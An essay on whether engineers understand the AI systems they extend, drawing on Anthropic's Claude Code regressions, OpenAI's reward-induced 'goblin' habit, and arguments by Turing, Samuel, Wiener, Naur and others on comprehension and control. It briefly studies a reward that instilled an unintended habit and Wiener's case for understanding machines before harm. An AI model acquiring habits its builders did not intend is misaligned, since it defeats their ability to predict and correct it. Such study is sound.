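# Whether the builders of AI systems come to understand what they extend

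## What it means for a builder to understand a system

Engineers build and extend AI systems that they only partly understand. A company may improve a system for years while nobody on its staff can fully explain its behavior. Its builders (the people who design, write, train or change the system, not those who use it) add code, attach new components, train the model further or replace it with a larger one. Each extension can teach them something about the system, but it also adds to what they have to understand. Whether they come to understand what they extend depends on how quickly they learn compared with how quickly the amount to learn grows. Their understanding may catch up, remain about as far behind, or fall further behind.

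In April 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic released a small change to Claude Code, an AI coding agent that edits files and runs programs itself, following instructions in ordinary language. Claude Code works under a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that Anthropic's engineers write. Claude Opus 4.7, the model they were about to release, tended to be wordy, so they added a line to the prompt that limited text between tool uses to 25 words, and the final answer to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests showed no harm, and the line went out with the new model on 16 April.

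By then, users had been complaining for weeks that Claude Code had got worse, and two earlier changes were partly responsible. While investigating, the engineers deleted lines of the prompt to measure what each one did, using a wider set of tests than before. One test showed that the length limit caused a 3% drop for both the new model and its predecessor, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* mentions that wordiness makes the model smarter on hard problems, which hints at what went wrong, but it doesn't explain the mechanism any further. The engineers had identified the line that did the damage but, as far as they reported, had not found out how it did so.

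Whether the builders understood their system depends on what we mean by the system and what we expect someone who understands it to be able to do.

### Three meanings of "the AI system"

Most of what engineers write by hand is the software around the model. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, calls this software the harness. It includes everything except the model, including the loop that calls the model repeatedly, the tools the model can use, the selection of text it receives and the permission checks. The harness of Mini-SWE-Agent, a research baseline, covers all the basic functions in roughly 100 lines, while the July 2026 version of OpenAI's Codex has about 1.1 million. Mini-SWE-Agent's developers report benchmark results in the same range as those of far larger systems, though with different models and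 at different dates. Most of the extra code in larger harnesses handles safety, user interfaces and other things that have little to do with solving the task, but someone still has to maintain it.

A harness is hard to understand for the same reasons as any large program, but its code has a definite meaning, and a patient person can trace what it does. Anthropic's account contains one such trace. On 26 March its engineers shipped a change that was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug made it clear the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude Code kept working with less and less record of why it was doing what it was doing. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The bug had got past human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and the engineers needed over a week to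 find and confirm it. Once they had, they could trace nearly every step from the faulty code to the users' complaints.

Nothing like that is available for a trained neural network, whose behaviour depends on numbers (weights) set by training rather than by hand. Engineers write the training program and choose the data and the rewards, but they do not write the procedure the finished network uses to answer a question. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that researchers "typically do not know how their models perform a given task".

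People also use "the AI system" to mean the model and harness together, working with real files, tools and users. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) argues that this interaction is the right thing to study, because an agent's behaviour depends on the harness as well as the model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a comparison in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The comparison used 50 tasks, so the difference is presumably between one success and six, which is limited evidence.

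In a controlled study, *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of the harness of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, on the same 50 bug-fixing tasks. The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39%, with no statistically significant improvement, while later releases used nearly twice as many tokens (the units of text by which providers measure and bill a model's work). One release, which came out a day after its predecessor, had rewritten search tools and a new format for the results that tools return to the model. Like its predecessor, it solved 26% of the tasks, but it used 52% more tokens. Every change in it had passed the project's automated checks, yet the model behaved differently with the new code.

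Anthropic's length limit is another example. Anyone could read the line, and nobody had changed the model's weights, but the engineers didn't know how the model would work with that line in place. A system's surroundings also include its users. In March, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code does before it answers, because its tests showed slightly worse results but much shorter waits. The engineers were roughly right about how the software would behave, but they misjudged the users, who preferred the better results, and the company reversed the change in April.

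### Four abilities

"Understanding" is just as loose a word. It can mean the ability to operate a system and get useful work out of it, to predict what it will do in an untried case, to explain why it does what it does, or to change it safely, so that the change has the intended effect and breaks nothing else. These abilities often go together, which is probably why one word covers them all, but a builder may have one without the others.

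OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which the abilities to operate, predict and explain a system arrived separately. Beginning with GPT-5.1, the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. OpenAI kept operating, improving and selling its models without knowing the reason. With GPT-5.4, its staff noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. They could now predict where goblins would appear, but not explain why they also appeared elsewhere.

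The explanation came from the training records. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had scored answers with creature words above answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. Mentions of creatures rose in nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, so the habit had apparently spread beyond the setting in which training rewarded it. This is a good explanation of where the behaviour came from, but it doesn't cover what happens inside the network when it produces a creature word. OpenAI did not need to know that to delete the reward and filter the training data.

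It did take time, however, because GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and that model had the habit too. In Codex, OpenAI resorted to a written instruction against goblins. OpenAI could therefore explain the behaviour before it could remove it from the newest model, whereas Anthropic removed the effect of its length limit without yet being able to explain it. Removing an effect this way is useful, and a good deal of engineering relies on it, but it only lets builders return to a version that worked and gives them little help with writing a better line.

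A builder who wants to extend a system needs above all to be able to change it safely, because every extension is a change. Predicting and explaining the system's behaviour matter as far as they help the builder do that. Tests can partly replace prediction and explanation, but both companies' troubles came from behaviour that their usual tests had not caught.

### How much understanding is enough

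A good standard for understanding a system is whether its builders know enough for the work they have to do. The standard cannot be knowing every part, because programmers have always built on libraries whose code they never read, and much of that software works and gets repaired when it fails. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 writings, mostly by practitioners, about gaps in people's understanding of working code. Its working definition is similar, treating the gap as the difference between the understanding available to a person or team and the understanding required for current or future work on the software.

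The gap therefore depends on the job. A team that will switch its system off next month may know very little about it and have almost no gap. If the same team must instead keep the system for ten years and move it to new hardware, the gap is large, even though the code and the team's knowledge of it are the same.

The word "available" also matters, since different people may hold the knowledge. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, points out that software development has never required any one person to understand a whole system. The team members need to understand enough between them and know whom to ask. She describes a team of students who stalled in the eighth week of a course because simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. They blamed messy code, but when she questioned them, none of them could explain why they had made certain design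 decisions or how the parts of the product should work together. They had lost the "theory" of the system, a term she takes from the computer scientist Peter Naur. If one student had still had that theory, the team might have managed despite the others' ignorance, at least until that student left.

Ginac (2026), in *Epistemological Debt*, sets a broader standard than sufficiency by counting the share of a system's behaviour that no maintainer can currently explain, whether or not anyone has work planned there. This has some merit, because failures also occur where no work is planned, and nobody can list in advance everything that future work will require people to understand. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, observes that a shortfall of this kind stays invisible until people need more understanding than they have. But Ginac's measure gives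 an obscure part that never fails the same weight as the part that handles payments. Sufficiency seems the better standard for builders, as long as we admit that they can only estimate it. Storey considers it a reliable sign of a bad estimate when a change produces something other than what its author expected.

Such a gap is called cognitive debt when it accumulates while the software still works. The name is a variation on technical debt, Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for the extra work that shipping immature code causes later. An engineer can find technical debt by inspecting the code, but cognitive debt is a gap in what people know, so a team with very tidy code can still have a lot of it. Rewriting the code does not reduce cognitive debt and may add to it, because nobody has understood the new version yet.

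The term does not yet have a settled meaning. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) separates Storey's sense, a team's loss of shared understanding, from an older sense that concerns individuals' mental engagement and skills and comes from a study of brain activity in 54 people writing essays. Several authors use "comprehension debt" for much the same thing Storey describes. The debt is not always accidental, since the builders of AI coding tools interviewed in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) knowingly accepted code that ran and put off understanding it.

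### A worked illustration

The arithmetic below uses invented numbers to illustrate what it would take for the gap to close.

Let R be the understanding required to change a system safely and U the part of it that the builders have, so that the gap is R − U. An extension adds r to what they need to know and u to what they do know. Between extensions they also lose a fraction f of U. People forget things and leave. Some of what they know also stops being true: Ginac imagines an engineer who still remembers perfectly how she built a payment service, and who looks for a fault in the wrong place because later changes have moved it. One extension therefore changes the gap by r − u + fU, and the gap shrinks only if

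u > r + fU.

Builders can fail to meet this condition even if they learn everything about the new part. Suppose that R is 100, U is 70, r is 10 and f is 0.05. If the builders learn all of the new part and nothing else, u is 10. Meanwhile, they lose 3.5 units of what they knew about the old parts, so the gap grows from 30 to 33.5. To bring the gap below 30, they have to learn more than 13.5 units. The extension added only 10, so they also have to learn something about the old parts as they work.

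This happened when Anthropic's engineers looked for the bug in Claude Code. The search led them through the places where three older parts of the system met, and the fix added almost nothing they would have to learn later. If u is 15, the gap falls from 30 to 28.5. If u is 7 because the builders took over the new part from someone else or from a coding agent and looked at it only briefly, the gap grows to 36.5.

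One might expect the builders who learn 15 units each time to get there in the end. They do not:

| Extensions made | Required (R) | Held (U) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 1 | 110 | 81.5 | 28.5 |
| 3 | 130 | 102.8 | 27.2 |
| 10 | 200 | 162.3 | 37.7 |
| 20 | 300 | 217.5 | 82.5 |

The gap between R and U stops shrinking and starts to grow when U passes 100. The builders then lose more than 5 units between extensions, so the 15 they learn no longer cover that loss plus the 10 that each extension adds to R. After n extensions they hold 300 − 230 × 0.95ⁿ units, which approaches u/f = 300 but never passes it, because at 300 they would forget as much as they learn. R keeps growing by 10 with each extension, without limit. To hold the gap steady when U is 200, they would have to learn 20 units from each extension, and most of the additional effort would go into keeping up what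 they already knew.

The pessimistic conclusion follows from assuming that every extension is alike, that loss is a fixed fraction, and that prior knowledge never makes learning easier. It is therefore not evidence about real systems. Anyone who thinks builders do catch up has to say which of these assumptions is wrong.

The account also treats understanding as a stock of equal units, but some units matter more than others. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) notes that a single component that is both opaque and critical can create a high debt on its own. A team that lacks 28.5 units may therefore be in no trouble or in a great deal, depending on which units it lacks. The units also depend on each other, since a fact about one part is often useless without a fact about another.

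Most important, R need not rise, because builders can delete things. The Qwen Code project removed 817 lines of unused code in one release, which left less code to know. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that the agent then used about 13% fewer tokens. A good theory can lower R further by replacing a long list of separate facts with one principle. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* similarly treats explanations of neural networks as compressions that carry over to new cases. If the builders in the example found a theory after the tenth extension that cut R from 200 to 185, and nothing they already knew became redundant, their gap would fall from 37.7 to 22.7, which is less than they started with. With everything else unchanged, it would widen again at the next extension.

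## The early dispute over whether machines outrun their makers

Before any learning machines existed, people argued about whether builders could fail to understand their own machines. The usual starting point is a remark that Ada Lovelace made in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything and could only do what "we know how to order it to perform". If this holds for computers in general, their builders have no gap in understanding to close, because they must already know how to do whatever the machine does.

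### Turing's answer to Lovelace

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave several replies to this objection. The simplest was that machines often surprised him, because he guessed hurriedly at what they would do and guessed wrong. He expected critics to answer that this showed only that his guesses were poor. But he thought the objection falsely assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Someone can write every instruction of a program and still have to run it to find out what it does.

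Elsewhere in the paper, Turing described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He knew the whole program, but he defied anyone who saw only its replies to learn enough from them to predict the reply to a number they had not tried.

Turing's more important reply concerned learning. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in conversation would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write it if they discarded nothing. He wanted a quicker method and suggested writing a much simpler program, comparable to a child's mind, and then teaching it. He observed that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil, though still able to predict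 its behaviour to some extent.

This answers Lovelace because the teacher knows how to order the machine to learn, but need not know how to do what the machine ends up doing. The teacher's ignorance follows from the reason for teaching the machine, which is to spare people the work of writing everything out. People who skip that work also miss what they would have learned from it. Modern training saves the same work on a much larger scale.

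### What Samuel knew about his checkers program

By the end of the decade, there was a program to check Turing's forecast against. Arthur Samuel worked at IBM and spent some of his spare time teaching a computer to play checkers. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that a computer could learn in eight or ten hours of playing time to play better than the person who had programmed it. This was not a very high standard. Fairly good amateurs who played one version partway through its training found it "tricky but beatable".

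The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach, on the assumption that its opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for it. In the version that matters most here, the score was a sum:

score = piece advantage + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆

Each x measured a feature of the board, such as how many kings a side had in the centre, and each w was a weight that the program adjusted for itself. After a move, it compared the score it had earlier given a position with the score it now got by looking further ahead. If the earlier score was too low, the features that had raised it needed more weight and those that had lowered it needed less. The program kept a record of how well each feature agreed with these corrections and calculated the weights from that record. From time to time, it replaced its least useful feature with one from a reserve list of 22.

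Samuel understood much of how his checkers program worked. He had defined all the features and written the rule that set their weights, and he could print the weights at any time. His paper lists the twelve leading weights after 42 games and 1,039 rounds of adjustment. The routines he itemised total about 6,800 instructions, and he did most of the detailed work himself.

Samuel did not know which weights made for good checkers, and he had built the program to find out. In the second series of tests, the program detected after 13 or 14 games that many features had started with the wrong sign, so it had been counting advantages as drawbacks or the reverse. Samuel had been unable to define some of the concepts that expert players seemed to use, and he had found other features more or less by accident. After 42 games, the feature with the heaviest weight combined safe mobility with control of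 the centre, and its weight was negative. Anyone could read that number, but a checkers player could not tell from the number alone why it should be negative.

Samuel also could not be sure that the learning would settle down. In the first 28 games, at least 20 different features held the top position, and two of them returned to it with their signs reversed. Samuel found several causes. For instance, bad moves by an opponent made the program's scoring wrongly appear too pessimistic. He made four main changes, and the next series of games was much steadier, but he warned that he had not run enough games to show that the procedure would always settle or find the best weights.

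The programmer could explain any single move as arithmetic, but he could not have predicted what the program would learn. He understood the learning procedure better after watching it go wrong. This is encouraging, but he had only 16 active weights to watch, and each belonged to a feature he had defined himself.

Samuel's program could outplay him but was still far from mastering the game. His later report, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, described a better learning method that still could not beat checkers masters. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, his work nevertheless left the false impression that checkers was solved, and researchers largely ignored the game for over 25 years.

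### Wiener's argument from speed

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, saw these checkers programs as a warning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He granted that people can, in principle, understand any machine they make "sooner or later", but argued that this understanding may come too late. His argument doesn't require machines to be cleverer than people or permanently mysterious.

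Wiener argued that because machines do some things far faster than people can, people may work out how a machine performed a task only long after it has finished. This matters because people control things by feedback, which means seeing what is happening, comparing it with what they want and correcting the difference. The power to switch a machine off is not enough if nobody knows when to use it. Wiener compared trying to control a machine without this knowledge to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work well but he cannot stand up because his body gives him no information about its position. He concluded that our understanding of machines has to develop in step with their performance if we are to prevent disasters.

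Wiener argued that if people can't intervene once a machine is running, they must at least make sure before they start it that it has the right purpose. He was not confident that they would. A machine that learned to direct a war by playing war games might win on points and sacrifice the country if the rules for winning did not match what the country wanted.

Wiener seems to me to rely too heavily on speed, as one of his own examples shows. The owner of a bottle factory sets it to produce as much as possible, and goes bankrupt because he finds out six months too late that he should have stopped. A person could easily have followed everything that happened in the factory. Samuel's program evaluated positions much faster than he could, but he could stop it and restore an earlier version, and a lost game did no harm.

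It is better to compare two lengths of time. Let Tᵤ be the time the builders need to understand enough to intervene, and Tₕ the time until they can no longer undo the harm. Wiener's problem arises when

Tᵤ > Tₕ.

A fast machine may shorten Tₕ, and so does any decision that is hard to reverse. Trials before release and the ability to restore an old version lengthen it. The argument is therefore sound but conditional, and it has to be made again for each system. For builders who keep extending a system, the start of the next extension is also a deadline. OpenAI missed that deadline when it traced the goblins to their cause only after the next model had started training. Wiener allowed for something like this when he wrote that the same difficulty arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

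### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in *Science* that September, in an article subtitled "A Refutation". In a passage that appears in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that has not gone in, apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are those of its programmer or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer also supplied.

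Samuel's own program fits this description well. It chose most of its weights, but Samuel fixed the piece-advantage term by hand, which gave the program the goal of capturing pieces and not losing them. He noted that if he had reversed the term's sign, the program would have learned to play better and better give-away checkers. The program learned by itself how useful kings in the centre were, but only as a means to the goal he had set.

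However, this mostly fails as a reply to Wiener, because the bottle factory has no will of its own and does exactly what its owner told it to do. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness", meaning people's laziness. The two men were closer on this point than either seems to have noticed. In comments drafted for a colleague two decades later, Samuel (1981) approvingly quoted an earlier statement by Wiener that the dangers of machines merely embody "our own stupidities and shortcomings". He still thought Wiener's later fears were "largely unjustified", because computers had contributed so much to human progress. They had, but that doesn't show whether people understand their machines in time to correct them.

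The word "derived" is also ambiguous. If every result of a programmer's rules counts as derived from the programmer's intentions, Samuel's claim is true of any program and gives no assurance about how one will behave. If he meant that the derived aims will serve the original ones, the claim is much more interesting, but it can be false. For example, OpenAI's engineers wrote the reward that led to the goblins without intending that result.

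In his reply to Wiener, Samuel acknowledged a possible exception to his argument: randomly connected networks that learn through rewards and punishments. He said that nobody would know their internal connections, and that if they became practical, people would have to look at them much more closely than he or Wiener had. His 1959 paper had set this approach aside. He thought practical devices of that kind were a long way off, and joked in a footnote that comparing the networks of the day with a flatworm's nervous system would be unfair to the worm. Such networks have since become practical, and today's language models are among them.

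### Programs with many authors

Wiener and Samuel both wrote as if a machine had one programmer, who either understood it or did not. Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT, questioned this in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium* (1967). He thought the popular belief that computers can do only what they are programmed to do confuses form with content. A programming language requires precise grammar, but people can use it to express ideas they have only half worked out.

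Minsky then described how such a program grows by patches that its programmer only partly understands. The programmer loses track of the details, can no longer predict the results and begins to hope that things will work. Minsky expected that several programmers would soon add advice to the same large program independently, each testing it on different examples. The program would get better at its task although none of them understood all of it, or it might get worse and nobody could repair it. It would then make little sense to say that the program does only what its programmer told it to do, because there would be no single programmer.

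Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT and best known for the conversational program ELIZA, took this up in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), in a chapter on incomprehensible programs. He thought the possibility Wiener raised had already come true in the large systems that governments and companies relied on. Teams had built these systems over many years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time they were in use. Any substantial change might break the system beyond repair, so in practice it could only grow.

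None of this requires a machine that learns. Whoever wrote each line of such a program may have understood it perfectly well at the time. But Weizenbaum offered an observation about institutions, not a measurement, and it proves less than it seems to because, as Storey points out, a team can share the knowledge. Minsky raised the harder problem that parts added by different people can interact to produce behavior that isn't in any single part, as happened in the Claude Code bug.

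### Where the arguments come apart

One of these arguments can be right in a case where another is wrong. Weizenbaum's complaint that nobody understands the program may apply in full to a payroll system written by forty people over twenty years. But that system has only the aims somebody gave it, and if it pays people the wrong amount in March, the company can correct this in April. A careful programmer who writes a short share-trading program alone understands every line and sets its purpose herself, but a mistake could lose her all her money before she notices, as Wiener feared. Samuel's claim that machines have only the aims people give them could fail without either of these problems, if one person slowly trained a network in a laboratory and it picked up a habit that she hadn't asked for and that didn't serve her purpose.

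The dispute leaves three claims that we can test with evidence from systems that engineers keep extending. Samuel's is that any aims a system appears to pursue come from its builders' instructions and serve what they intended. We can check this by tracing unexpected behaviour back through the records of the system's training. Wiener's is that builders often understand a system only after it has done damage or after they have extended it again, which we can check by comparing the dates of the failure, the explanation and the next release. Weizenbaum's claim needs a stronger form than he gave it, which is that as a system passes through many hands, even the whole team together no longer knows enough to change it safely. We can test this by asking the team for a change and seeing whether they can predict what it will do.

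## How writing and changing a program builds understanding of it

How a team responds to a request for a change shows a lot about how well it understands a program. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) described a group of programmers, group A, who had written a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a computer can run. The compiler worked very well. Group B wanted a compiler for a slightly larger version of the language, on a different computer, and decided to build on group A's. Under a contract, group A supplied the annotated program text, a good deal of written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

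Group B designed ways to add the new features and sent them to group A for review. In several major cases, the designs did not use facilities that the compiler's structure already offered, though the documentation discussed them at length. Group B instead proposed patches that would have ruined the structure. Group A's members spotted the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design.

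Group B finished its compiler with this help. Other programmers in the same organisation later took it over without guidance from group A. After about ten years, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible but additions of many kinds had made it entirely ineffective.

Naur's other case is a system of about 200,000 lines that monitors industrial production. Its producer adapts each copy to the customer's sensors and displays. The producer's own programmers, who installed the system and found its faults, had worked on it full time for several years, starting while it was still being designed. They relied almost entirely on the annotated program text and what they already knew, and could think of no further documentation that would help. Other groups of programmers, who ran particular installations, had the documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff.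 They regularly had problems that the producer's programmers traced to a poor understanding of the documentation and easily solved.

### What the authors of a program know

Naur concluded that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. People can fish or make jokes intelligently without having a theory of what they are doing, but those who have one can also explain what they do, answer questions about it and argue about it. For example, someone who has Newton's theory of mechanics knows that force equals mass times acceleration, and can also see how the law applies to pendulums and planets and recognise similar cases.

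According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things. She can explain how the program relates to the activity it supports, including which part of that activity each piece of code handles. She can justify why each part is the way it is. And when somebody asks for a new feature, she can see how it resembles what the program already does, and so how best to add it. Group B could not reliably do the third, although it had everything that group A had written down.

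Writing a program builds this knowledge because programmers have to choose among many different texts that can produce the same behaviour. Naur observed that calling one of these texts simple or well structured makes sense only by comparison with the others. The programmers have considered and rejected some of those others, but readers usually see only the final text.

LaToza's *Theories of Program Comprehension in the Age of LLMs* lists 371 questions about code that developers found hard to answer. The largest group, with 42 questions, is about reasons, such as why the programmers did something one way and not another, or whether they left out a check on purpose. The list suggests that people reading code often lack this knowledge, but not that it is impossible to write down, since a one-line comment could have answered many of these questions.

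Naur opposed the view that programming is the production of program text, which implies that a builder who has the code has everything the programming produced. That view is still common, even in Denmark, his own country. *What Is Programming?*, in Communications of the ACM, reports a survey of 81 people who teach introductory programming in Danish higher education. In their definitions of programming, 35% focused on writing lines of code or instructions.

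### Can a new team revive a dead program?

Naur called a program alive while a team that has its theory controls it, and dead once that team breaks up, even if computers still run it. The death becomes visible when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur called it "strictly impossible" for a new team to re-establish the theory from documentation alone. He advised the new team to discard the old program text and solve the problem afresh, which he thought would cost no more and possibly less.

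This would be a serious problem for builders who inherit a system, but Naur weakened the claim almost at once. He added that reviving a dead program is "at best costly", which implies that it is possible. He also said the revived theory may differ from the original and not quite match the program text. He probably meant that a new team can't recover the original programmers' theory, which may well be true. But the team needs only enough understanding to do its work, and a different theory may provide that.

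People do revive old code. In *Measuring Program Comprehension*, Xia, Bao and colleagues (2018) interviewed two engineers who had led a project to re-engineer old systems with little or no documentation. Their developers had to start by reading the source code and writing the missing documents. The engineers called this extremely hard and said it took more than 90% of the developers' time. Their experience is evidence against the claim that revival is "strictly impossible" and strong evidence that it is "costly". It doesn't show whether a fresh start would have been cheaper.

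Naur's argument that readers cannot acquire a program's theory from text alone also has a gap. He reasoned that a theory depends on recognising similarities, and that no list of criteria can capture these, just as none can capture the similarity of two faces or two tunes. He concluded that nobody can write the theory down. But people learn to recognise a composer's style by listening to the music, without a list of criteria or a meeting with the composer. Code also provides examples, since every existing feature shows how programmers met some earlier demand. A reader might therefore acquire a theory from a text that doesn't state it.

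Naur could reply that group B had plenty of examples and still missed the structure. But group B was only at the design stage, and we don't know how much its members would have worked out alone. The later programmers are better evidence for Naur, because they had about ten years and the structure still decayed. However, they may have understood the structure and been in too much of a hurry to preserve it.

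Two cases can't settle this. Naur chose them from his own experience and that of people he knew because they seemed significant to him. Nobody compared equally able groups working on the same program with and without its authors' advice. The producer's programmers in the monitoring case had years of practice as well as contact with the design, and they may have been better programmers. The cases show that full documentation can fail to convey a design to motivated professionals, but not that it always will.

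### How programmers work out what code does

Naur held that programmers who have a program's theory are already prepared for the kinds of demand that lead to changes, so they learn little about the program by changing it. But he also thought that newcomers acquire the theory by doing the work under guidance, much as people learn to play an instrument. Programmers whose theory is incomplete, which on a large system includes nearly everyone, can presumably learn from changes too.

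In 1983, Ruven Brooks published a model of how programmers come to understand a program. As *Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension* (Tiemens, 1989) explains, the programmer first forms a primary hypothesis about what the whole program does, often just from its name. From this she derives more specific hypotheses until she reaches one that she can check against the code. If she thinks the program sorts numbers, she may look for a pair of loops that contain a comparison and an exchange of two values. Brooks called such clues beacons. Once she is satisfied, she ties those lines to the hypothesis and returns to another hypothesis. She has understood the program completely when she has accounted for all of its code in this way and no hypothesis is left over.

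Susan Wiedenbeck tested whether beacons matter by having programmers study a program briefly and then recall it. Experts recalled 77% of the lines that served as beacons and 47% of the other lines. Novices recalled 13% of the beacon lines and 30% of the others, partly because they remembered the beginning of the program best and many of the beacons were deep inside it.

Tiemens also notes that people testing a guess about a program can rarely think of many other explanations for its behaviour, so they tend to keep trying to fit the code to the guess they already have. Someone who sees numbers come out in ascending order is unlikely to give up the idea that the program sorts them just because she can't find the code that does it.

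Good guesses also require some familiarity with the kind of program. *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution* (von Mayrhauser and Vans, 1995) compares Brooks's model with others in which understanding builds up from the code. Nancy Pennington found that programmers reading completely new code first work out the order in which its steps run. They group lines into chunks, name each chunk and then group the chunks. For example, they may group a queue of waiting jobs, a timer and some code that removes a job when its time is up as "the scheduler", and then treat the scheduler as one part of "process management". Programmers also translate the code into statements about the world, so they read a line that subtracts "sold" from "pcboards" as reducing the inventory by the number of circuit boards sold. This translation is the first of the abilities that Naur ascribed to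 someone who has the theory of a program.

Experienced programmers can group very large pieces of code into single chunks. LaToza quotes three developers on the same code from a text editor. One less experienced developer read a function for ten minutes without noticing that it changed anything. Another spent twelve minutes and correctly described, step by step, how it checked and replaced stored values. An experienced developer needed about a minute to say that it was "just updating a cache", a store of results the program keeps to avoid working them out again.

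Von Mayrhauser and Vans combined the two directions, top-down and bottom-up, in one model because the programmers in their experiments kept switching between them. A programmer reading line by line may notice a beacon, form a hypothesis about the whole section, look for support and return to reading line by line when she meets code she doesn't recognise. This seems right, but the evidence comes mostly from small programs. Pennington's programs had 200 lines, and von Mayrhauser and Vans found only one experiment that used more than 40,000 lines.

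### What one small fix teaches

Xia and colleagues recorded a developer searching for a bug in software that dealt with several stock exchanges. A general class (a unit of code), StockExchange, held what the exchanges had in common, and classes for China, the United States, India and Singapore built on it. The developer had to understand the general class and then go through the national ones to find the faulty method. The classes and the search are real, but the fault and the details below are invented to show the steps.

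Suppose customers in Singapore are paying the trading fee twice. The developer guesses that the Singapore class calculates the fee wrongly, so she looks there for a method with "fee" in its name. She finds none and gives up that hypothesis. She then reads the general class's method for settling a sale line by line. It multiplies the price by the number of shares, subtracts a fee and passes the result to another method, which has a different version for each country. She can now think of the whole method as "work out the proceeds, then apply the local rules".

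From this chunk she forms a better guess, that Singapore's local rules subtract the fee again. She compares the four versions and finds that three deduct only tax, while Singapore's also deducts an unexplained amount equal to the fee. She deletes the line that deducts it, and the tests pass.

The developer learned about old code, as Anthropic did in its search for the Claude Code bug. She now knows that fees belong in the general class and taxes in the national ones. If she still remembers this when somebody wants to add a fifth country, it will help.

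She has still learned only about the parts that the search led her through. Tiemens notes that someone correcting the format of a program's output has no reason to explore how the program reads its input. This developer knows no more than before about how customers open accounts. She also doesn't know why the line she deleted was there. If the exchange in Singapore does charge a second fee of the same size, she has introduced a bug by removing a correct deduction, and the customers who complained were wrong. She can't tell from the code whether it does. Naur is right that she needs knowledge of the business here, and the quickest way to get it is to ask someone who was there when the line was added.

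### How much time comprehension takes

Xia and colleagues measured how much of their working time developers spend understanding programs. They installed software on developers' computers at two Chinese outsourcing companies and recorded mouse and keyboard activity for two weeks. The final sample covered 3,148 hours of work by 78 professional developers on seven projects. On average, the developers spent about 58% of their time on comprehension, 24% on navigation (searching and moving around in code and other material), 5% on editing and 13% on other things.

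These are shares of the time that developers spent working at their computers, excluding meetings and long breaks. The median was only about 37 hours in ten working days. The software inferred comprehension from behaviour, counting most mouse movement without typing and every pause of between one second and five minutes. A developer who stopped to plan the next line, or to think about something unrelated, therefore counted as comprehending. In a reassuring but small check, two developers each reviewed four hours of their own screen recordings, and their labels agreed with the software's totals to within a quarter of a percentage point.

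Much of the 58% had little to do with the developers' own programs. They spent 27% of their time on comprehension in web browsers, 20% in programming tools and 10% in documents. In a sample of the web pages they visited, 43% were searches for solutions to technical problems. One developer searched three times before he found out how to connect a database to a Java program. He learned something about Java and databases, but probably not much about the system he was working on. The developers therefore probably spent well under 58% of their time understanding the system itself, though still several times as much as they spent editing.

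More experienced developers spent less of their time on comprehension. The share was 66% for those with less than three years in the profession, 56% for those with three to five years, and 44% for those with more than five. A senior developer explained that, after more than 20 projects, a requirements document was often enough to know what the code would look like, because most of the projects were similar. A project of an unfamiliar kind would still take a long time to understand.

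Prior knowledge apparently made learning easier, at least for builders who stay with one kind of system. This would contradict the assumption in the earlier arithmetic. But Xia and colleagues measured time, not learning. The senior developers may have spent less time because they had different tasks, or because they wrongly thought they had understood and stopped reading sooner.

Developers spent some of their comprehension time recovering what earlier programmers had known but not passed on. Xia and colleagues examined 200 sessions in which developers spent more than 20 minutes on comprehension. Missing or inadequate comments contributed to 46% of the sessions, and meaningless names to 38%. In 30 sessions, the developers added comments once they had worked out what the code did, which should make it easier for the next reader to understand.

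### Why builders overrate what they understand

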